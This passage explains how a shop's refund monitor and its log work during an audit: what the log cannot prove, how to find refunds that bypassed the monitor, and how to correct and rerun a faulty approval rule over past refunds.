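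The log also cannot prove that the facts recorded in it were true, or that every refund passed through the monitor. An auditor can check for refunds that bypassed the monitor by looking for payments on the bank statement that have no entry in the log.

Finding a wrong rule takes someone who knows what the shop intended, such as a manager who sees the $515 refund and asks why nobody approved it. The records are most useful after that, because the shop can correct the rule, run it on the stored facts of every past refund, and list each payment that should have gone to a manager first. If the mistake had caused refusals, rerunning the corrected rule would show which customers the shop still owes money.
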